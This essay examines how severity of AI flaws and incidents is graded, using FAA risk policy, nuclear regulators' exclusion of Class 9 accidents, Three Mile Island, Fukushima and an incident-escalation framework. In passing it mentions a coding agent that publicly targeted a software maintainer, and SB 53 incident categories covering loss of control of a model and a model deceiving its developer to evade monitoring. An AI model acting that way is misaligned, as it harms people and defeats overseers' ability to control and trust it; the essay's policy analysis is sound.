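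Air traffic control already works partly this way. FAA panels plot every credible effect of a hazard with its own likelihood, so one hazard can appear at several points on the chart. In its 2023 risk policy, the FAA redefined its severity classes to cover every outcome without overlapping. An analyst can therefore add up the likelihoods of the worst classes without counting anything twice, which is how one would build an exceedance curve. The policy's charts also use a logarithmic scale for likelihood, so they can show both common and very rare effects.

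### Estimating what nobody has observed

The severe end of the curve is the hardest to fill in because the worst outcomes may never have happened. Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how likely such outcomes are. For a nuclear power plant, they map the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each, partly from the known failure rates of the parts.

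*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of that method for general-purpose systems. An assessor starts with the system's characteristics, such as its capabilities, knowledge and tools, and traces how these could lead to harm in the outside world. The assessor then estimates the severity of the harm, on a six-level scale, and its likelihood. The estimates are broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is seldom enough historical data for a precise figure. Assessors also record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

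With this method, a panel grading the dropped "not" could take the number of discharge letters from usage data and the error rate from tests. It would have to use judgement to estimate how often doctors sign letters without reading them, and would mark that figure as an assumption. It might conclude that the flaw causes between one and ten deaths a year. The panel could also give a likelihood to a chain of events that nobody has yet seen, which a cut-off based on observed use would leave out.

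The weakness is that a neural network has no equivalent of valves and pumps with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an AI system may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. Many of the numbers will therefore be expert guesses, and two careful assessors could differ by several bands. With a written list of assumptions they could at least find out why, whereas a single grade would hide the disagreement.

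### Use that the statistics miss

Anyone can download a model with public weights and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. Wisakanto and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found open models only slightly behind closed ones. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines has a good reason to choose an open model. The developer's statistics would then include none of the discharge letters the model wrote.

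Usage statistics cover only part of business use. The pilot studies with outside researchers excluded Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers, and OpenAI says that its data on individual accounts probably underrepresent business and technical uses. OpenAI publishes a separate data series on organisations, and Anthropic's *Economic Index* includes API traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic. But some customers' data are unavailable even to the developer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company keeps no prompts or answers from eligible API customers after processing a request.

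According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI is testing a system that would look for patterns of misuse and send the company a narrow safety signal without revealing the text. This signal would probably miss a model that occasionally drops the word "not" from a hospital's letters, because the hospital is not misusing the model.

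Old usage data doesn't include new uses. Anthropic's June 2026 report says that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks the model carries out on its own. This shift changes the unit being counted as well as the mix of uses, because a session that runs for hours has many more chances for error than a short chat. The FAA requires a new assessment when someone plans a change to the system or when monitoring reveals a new hazard or a control that doesn't work. A developer could similarly regrade its system's flaws whenever a new kind of use appears in the data.

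Misclassified conversations may be the largest problem for rare uses. Anthropic's original tests found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the group the tool had assigned them to. That is 60 times the catastrophic share in the worked example. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but the tool assigns each conversation to only one group. If somebody asks about a tennis club, a lease and their father's discharge letter in one conversation, the letter may not appear in the statistics.

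Poorly worded questions can also distort the results. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and provides no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic removed one question's results from a study by University of Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can check the results against the conversations. Anthropic advises researchers not to base strong claims about how common a harm is on the groups, and recommends using questions with fixed answers instead.

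Most of these gaps hide serious uses, so usage data are better grounds for raising a grade than for lowering one. If hundreds of accounts turn out to be writing discharge letters with the model, the panel has to treat that context as credible, even if the terms of use forbid it. If no letters appear in the data, some may still be in a group the tool dropped, in the traffic of a customer whose data the developer never keeps, or on a hospital's own computers.

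## How grading in context can understate the worst harms

Suppose 10,000 organisations use the invented model, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance a year that a dropped "not" kills somebody. A panel at any one of them could reasonably decide that death isn't a credible outcome, since even over 30 years the chance is only 0.3%. But the expected number of deaths across all the organisations is one a year, or about 30 in 30 years.

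Every panel calculates its grade correctly, but a developer or regulator would be wrong to conclude from 10,000 low grades that the flaw is harmless. Asking more panels would not help, because each leaves out the same small chance, and the omissions add up instead of cancelling out.

Organisations would also be slow to learn of the error from experience. If the deaths are independent, about 9,970 of the organisations would have had none after 30 years, and the chance that any would have had two is under 5%. Each organisation that had a death could sincerely describe it as a freak accident, and only somebody who compared the reports would notice how alike the accidents were.

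### Other reasons why grades come out too low

Deployments of the same model can fail together, and a panel may not realise that the safeguards it relies on can fail with them. For example, the family doctor's practice might use software that checks hospital letters against the patient's record. If that software runs on the same model, it may misread the record in the same way and miss the mistake, even though the panel counted it as an independent check.

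A correct grade can also go out of date. In the earlier example, the worst harm from the hospital's discharge letters was graded major rather than catastrophic because the signing doctor read each letter with the patient's notes open. After a year of accurate letters, busy doctors will probably open the notes less often. The grade would then be too low, even though nobody had changed the software or announced a new use.

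Grading events one at a time misses harm that adds up across them. In the bookkeeping example, a panel grading the loss at any one of the 30,000 firms would have called it negligible.

Finally, the people who grade a flaw may gain from a low grade, because a high one can oblige a developer to pay for repairs or a hospital to give up a useful tool. Describing a deployment involves judgement, for example about how carefully doctors check letters, so a company can choose the more flattering description without writing anything false. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that for most types of AI incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the hazard before it causes harm, and they have the least reason to report it.

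### The maximum credible accident

Nuclear regulators spent decades deciding which accidents were credible, and their mistakes are well documented. In the 1950s, a company that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to estimate the radiation dose from the "maximum credible accident". According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), companies made widely varying assumptions about how much radioactivity would escape and what dose would be acceptable.

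In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the regulator, introduced rules on where companies could build reactors. It used the maximum credible accident to judge both the site and the containment building around the reactor. The AEC assumed that the building would hold. Its other assumptions look pessimistic, with a large part of the core melting and all of the noble gases and half of the iodine escaping into the building.

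Reactors then grew much larger. The NRC's history *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* describes how a task force concluded in 1967 that a meltdown could breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. The task force still considered a meltdown improbable, but nobody had yet calculated the probability. The AEC later commissioned a study to do so.

In December 1971, before that study was ready, the AEC proposed sorting accidents into nine classes for the environmental reports that NEPA required. Class 8 contained the *design-basis accidents*, which engineers must design a plant to withstand. Class 9 involved a series of failures worse than those, and people used the term loosely for a meltdown. Companies had to analyse Classes 2 to 8, but could leave out Class 1 because it was trivial and Class 9 because it was too unlikely.

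The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1980) reprints the AEC's reasoning that the consequences of Class 9 accidents could be severe, but their probability was "so small that their environmental risk is extremely low". Critics objected that the AEC had provided no supporting analysis. The AEC never finalized its proposal, but regulators followed it for most plants. In a draft paper, *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, the senior NRC official Denton estimates that staff spent about one working day on the accident section of each environmental impact statement.

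The AEC also had a reason to prefer reassuring answers, because it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. The NRC's *No Undue Risk* recounts press reports that the AEC harassed employees who argued for strict safety standards and stopped research that cast doubt on emergency cooling. Congress broke up the AEC in 1975 and gave regulation to the new, independent NRC. But the NRC kept excluding Class 9 accidents, so the conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation.

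Courts accepted the exclusion too. In *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, decided on 26 December 1978, an appeals court held that the NRC did not have to consider the environmental effects of Class 9 accidents (Environmental Law Reporter, 1979). The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened three months later.

### What Three Mile Island and Fukushima showed

On 28 March 1979, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Operators misunderstood what was happening and made it worse. The NRC had analysed this type of fault when it licensed the plant, and had expected milder consequences than from a large pipe break. But it later acknowledged that its analysis had left out the combination of equipment failures and human errors that occurred.

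Each failure at Three Mile Island was fairly ordinary, and the operators' mistakes followed from the confusion the earlier failures had caused. A panel that limits the number of further failures it will consider could miss an accident like this.

NRC staff could not agree on which class the accident belonged to. According to the NRC, the staff's position was that it was Class 9. Anderson (1979), in *Comments on Response to Board Question Concerning Class 9 Accidents*, argued that it was not, partly on the grounds that no fuel had melted. About half of the fuel had in fact melted, though nobody could see that in August 1979. Anderson called the consequences "rather trivial" and placed the accident in a mixture of Classes 2, 3 and 5. He was on firmer ground in arguing that the AEC had designed the classes for hypothetical accidents and that a real one need not fit any of them.

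Denton's draft considers a compromise in which the NRC would move accidents like Three Mile Island, which "must now be considered credible", into Class 8 and keep a smaller Class 9 for accidents still too unlikely to matter. The staff recommended against this because they could not say precisely where the new boundary should be.

In June 1980 the NRC withdrew the whole scheme. It said that the definition of Class 9 was too imprecise to use, and that the exclusion covered the accidents that made up most of the risk according to its own study. Both reasons are relevant to any limit of this kind. Environmental impact statements then had to consider meltdowns and give about equal attention to probability and consequences. They also could not cover only the accidents that people could reasonably expect to occur, which is almost the wording of the FAA's test for credibility. In *Class 9 Accident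 Analyses*, Tedesco (1981) applied the new policy by asking the Tennessee Valley Authority to analyse Class 9 accidents for two planned reactors.

The NRC added that the change did not mean it lacked confidence in its earlier conclusions. Two commissioners objected to that passage and called the old position on Class 9 erroneous.

Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it ended without a general evacuation. In severity grading, its actual harm was moderate and its potential harm was very high. A prediction that a meltdown would be catastrophic for the public would also have been wrong in this case.

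In December 1979 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended studying whether a serious accident at one reactor could stop operators from keeping neighbouring reactors safe. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami more than 45 feet high damaged all six reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan. That July, an NRC task force recommended that American plants prepare for accidents at several reactors at once and recheck their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years.

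At Fukushima, a single wave got past the protection of every reactor on the site, which shows what can go wrong when a panel assesses one unit at a time. It does not show that American limits would have failed, because the plant was under Japanese regulation. The advice to recheck hazards every ten years would also suit an AI panel, but with a much shorter interval, because the software changes every few months.

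The nuclear record is also biased. Regulators excluded many accidents from their analysis, and people remember the two that happened rather than the many that have not. The record is good evidence that analysts should not drop a whole class of accident because experts agree it is unlikely, but it does not show how often such exclusions are wrong.

### When the analysis is more likely to fail than the system

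A panel that calculates a tiny probability has another problem, which is that the calculation may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert's estimate is only the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

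The first term is the expert's estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the probability of catastrophe. The total is slightly over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

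The correction matters only for very small estimates. If the report's estimate had been one in 10,000, an extra one in a million would have raised the total by 1%. Adding the same amount to the FAA's floor of 10⁻¹¹ would multiply the total by about 100,000. A single organisation in the opening example can therefore largely ignore this argument, but a developer needs to account for it when dismissing a flaw because its calculated risk is below the floor.

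One in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the best ones. They also put the rate of dose errors in hospital drug charts at 1 to 2%, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation.

Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, and they conclude that its safety report should not be the final word. They take their example of a flaw that experts overlooked from an older collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Critics feared that the Brookhaven machine might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance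 of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated an even lower risk.

*Probing the Improbable* is weakest on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be, yet the result is directly proportional to it. Their approach is more convincing as a reason to distrust very small probabilities than as a way to calculate better ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large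 Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support an estimate that low.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same objection as "Pascal's mugging" and answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer may work for AI as a whole, but not for individual flaws. A misspelled drug name has a plausible way to kill someone but only a tiny chance of doing so, so it falls between the pencil and the collider.

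The best remedy Ord and colleagues offer is a second, independent argument. The catastrophe could then happen only if both arguments were flawed, which is less likely than a flaw in one. AI panels may find it hard to get a second argument. If 10,000 organisations all copy the developer's figure for how often the model drops a "not", they are relying on the same argument, and a mistake in that figure makes all their grades wrong.

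### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well a set of rules picks out serious AI incidents. Their framework sorts incidents into three groups. *Escalate* means the incident needs international coordination, *alert* means countries should share information or offer support, and *discard* means no international response is necessary.

Assessors apply eight criteria in order:

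1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does existing law exclude the incident, as it may for military uses?
3. Is it on a short list of events that always require escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach at least the fourth of five severity levels?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Is there permanent damage in one country that affects others?
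8. Was it a near-miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Gomez and colleagues walked ten incidents through these questions, then changed some of the facts to find out when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with an AI coding tool; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
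| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems; an AI company's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

None of the three cases was discarded for low severity. The ricin plot was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in it, the military case because military uses were out of scope, and the shooting because AI was a possible means of detection rather than a cause. Someone who saw only that the cases were discarded might wrongly assume they were minor, much as a reader of an old environmental report might have assumed a plant was safe because the report didn't mention meltdowns.

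Security researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the incident's actual severity 2 to 3 and its potential severity, if criminals had exploited the weakness, 4 to 5. The incident did not meet the severity criterion, which counts only harm that has occurred. It did meet the near-miss criterion, but this led to an alert instead of an escalation. A panel that graded by the worst credible outcome would have put the incident at or near the top of the scale.

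The deepfakes were dangerous because there were so many of them. Thousands of people, acting independently, used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including children, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at 2 to 3 and the millions together at 4 to 5. The incident qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion let assessors treat the images as one case.

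However, the paper also reports that the deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm by the scale's numerical descriptions. They reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining them. The higher rating therefore seems to reflect the assessors' judgement that the harm was obviously severe. That judgement is probably correct, but another team would find it hard to reproduce.

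The test is more useful for finding out why a rule misses something than for measuring how often it does, so five escalations out of ten is not a detection rate. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, designed the framework and did the grading, with no independent list of which incidents deserved escalation. Two of the ten cases also involve the same set of propaganda websites.

### Pooling reports that share a cause

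The most direct way to fix the error in the opening example is to add the deployments together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) similarly requires financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause before checking whether the total is large enough to report. Its thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, losses of €100,000 and disruption lasting more than 24 hours. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining incidents.

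For the dropped "not", pooling near-misses would be better than pooling deaths. The developer might never hear about one death a year across 10,000 organisations, especially if doctors blamed it on the patient's illness. If there were 100 near-misses for every death and people reported one in ten, the developer would receive about ten reports a year of the same mistake and could repair the model without waiting for more deaths.

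The result depends on how broadly the developer defines the shared cause. Gomez and colleagues allow three kinds: technical (such as a software fault), capability (something the model can do) and contextual (similar circumstances of use). A cause as broad as "the model misstates text" would group the dropped "not" with misspellings, wrong dates and thousands of other errors, and the total would reach the top grade almost regardless of which errors were included. The panel needs some evidence that one repair would fix everything in the group.

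Somebody also has to collect all the reports in one place, because similar failures may occur in models from different companies and no developer can see its competitors' data. Even complete sharing between AI companies would not have been enough to identify the Russian influence campaign, because it was intelligence work, journalism and independent audits of the media that revealed the pattern.

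### Alarms that never stop

Pooling can create the opposite problem. Some harms from AI are always present somewhere, so a trigger based on the worldwide total is always met. Gomez and colleagues use the example of psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI's figures suggest that several hundred thousand ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis each week, in many countries at once. A trigger that responds to the existence of such cases would be met every week, giving no new information. But if the framework ignores them, one of the largest harms never triggers a response.

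Regulators can also dilute the most important items when they try to make up for an exclusion. After Three Mile Island, the NRC drafted a long plan of safety improvements. Its advisory committee complained in January 1980 that the plan was comprehensive but not selective, and that this served "to dilute the items important to safety". The NRC eventually approved only some of the items. Sidhu and colleagues expect a similar burden in AI monitoring, where people have to sort through many automatic alerts and the volume is likely to grow.

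Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, in which an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm triggers an alarm. They borrow the idea from finance, where firms compare their fraud losses with a normal level. Developers would first have to agree on categories, since OpenAI's signs of mental health emergencies and Anthropic's disempowerment potential only partly overlap. They would then need to measure harm continuously instead of through occasional studies, and finally set a threshold for each category.

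An alarm based on yearly counts would work poorly for rare deaths. If one death a year is normal, chance alone would produce four or more about once in 50 years. If the developer set the alarm at four and the true rate doubled, the alarm would have only a 14% chance of going off in any given year. A doubling is much easier to detect in near-misses because there are more of them. If ten reports a year is normal and the alarm is set at 18, false alarms would be about as rare, and the alarm would have a 70% chance of detecting a doubling within a year.

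A change alarm also has a serious flaw, because it uses the existing level of harm as its baseline. If one person dies every year, the rate never changes, so the alarm never sounds. Unless an outside body sets the baseline, a developer could also start measuring after the harm had become common.

An absolute ceiling covers part of this gap. The Bank of England requires financial firms to define the point at which a disruption to an important service becomes intolerable, however gradually the disruption builds. In 1986 the NRC adopted a similar ceiling for reactors, with the goal of keeping an average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. A ceiling for AI would count deaths that occur steadily each year, but somebody would have to decide publicly how many such deaths are acceptable.

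### Short lists of events that always count

A few kinds of event should be reported at the first case, without waiting for a rate to change. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. They don't have to show that anyone else is in danger or estimate how far the disease might spread. This doesn't cause constant alarms because the list is short and the events on it are rare.

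Gomez and colleagues would list three events for AI: a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; somebody steals a model's weights; or a developer loses control of a model. They argue that reporting before harm occurs makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm. A stolen model easily meets the last condition, because the developer may know about the theft but never learn what the thief did with the model.

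SB 53 goes only part of the way. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines four critical safety incidents:

| Event | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Yes, death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk leads to harm | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

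Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has since adopted the same definition. Under this definition, a developer that discovered the theft of its most capable model would not have to report it until somebody was hurt.

Even the entry on deception is less automatic than the rule for smallpox. It does not apply if the model deceived its developer during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Someone also has to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, which no test can confirm in the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox. The developer usually makes that judgement first, so the entry partly depends on the self-interested grading that such a list could avoid.

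A list also covers only the dangers that someone chose to include. If a model occasionally drops the word "not" but hasn't yet hurt anyone, none of the entries proposed by Gomez and colleagues or defined in SB 53 would cover it. Adding every ordinary flaw that could kill would make the list too long to serve its purpose. Somebody still has to pool and count the reports of those flaws.
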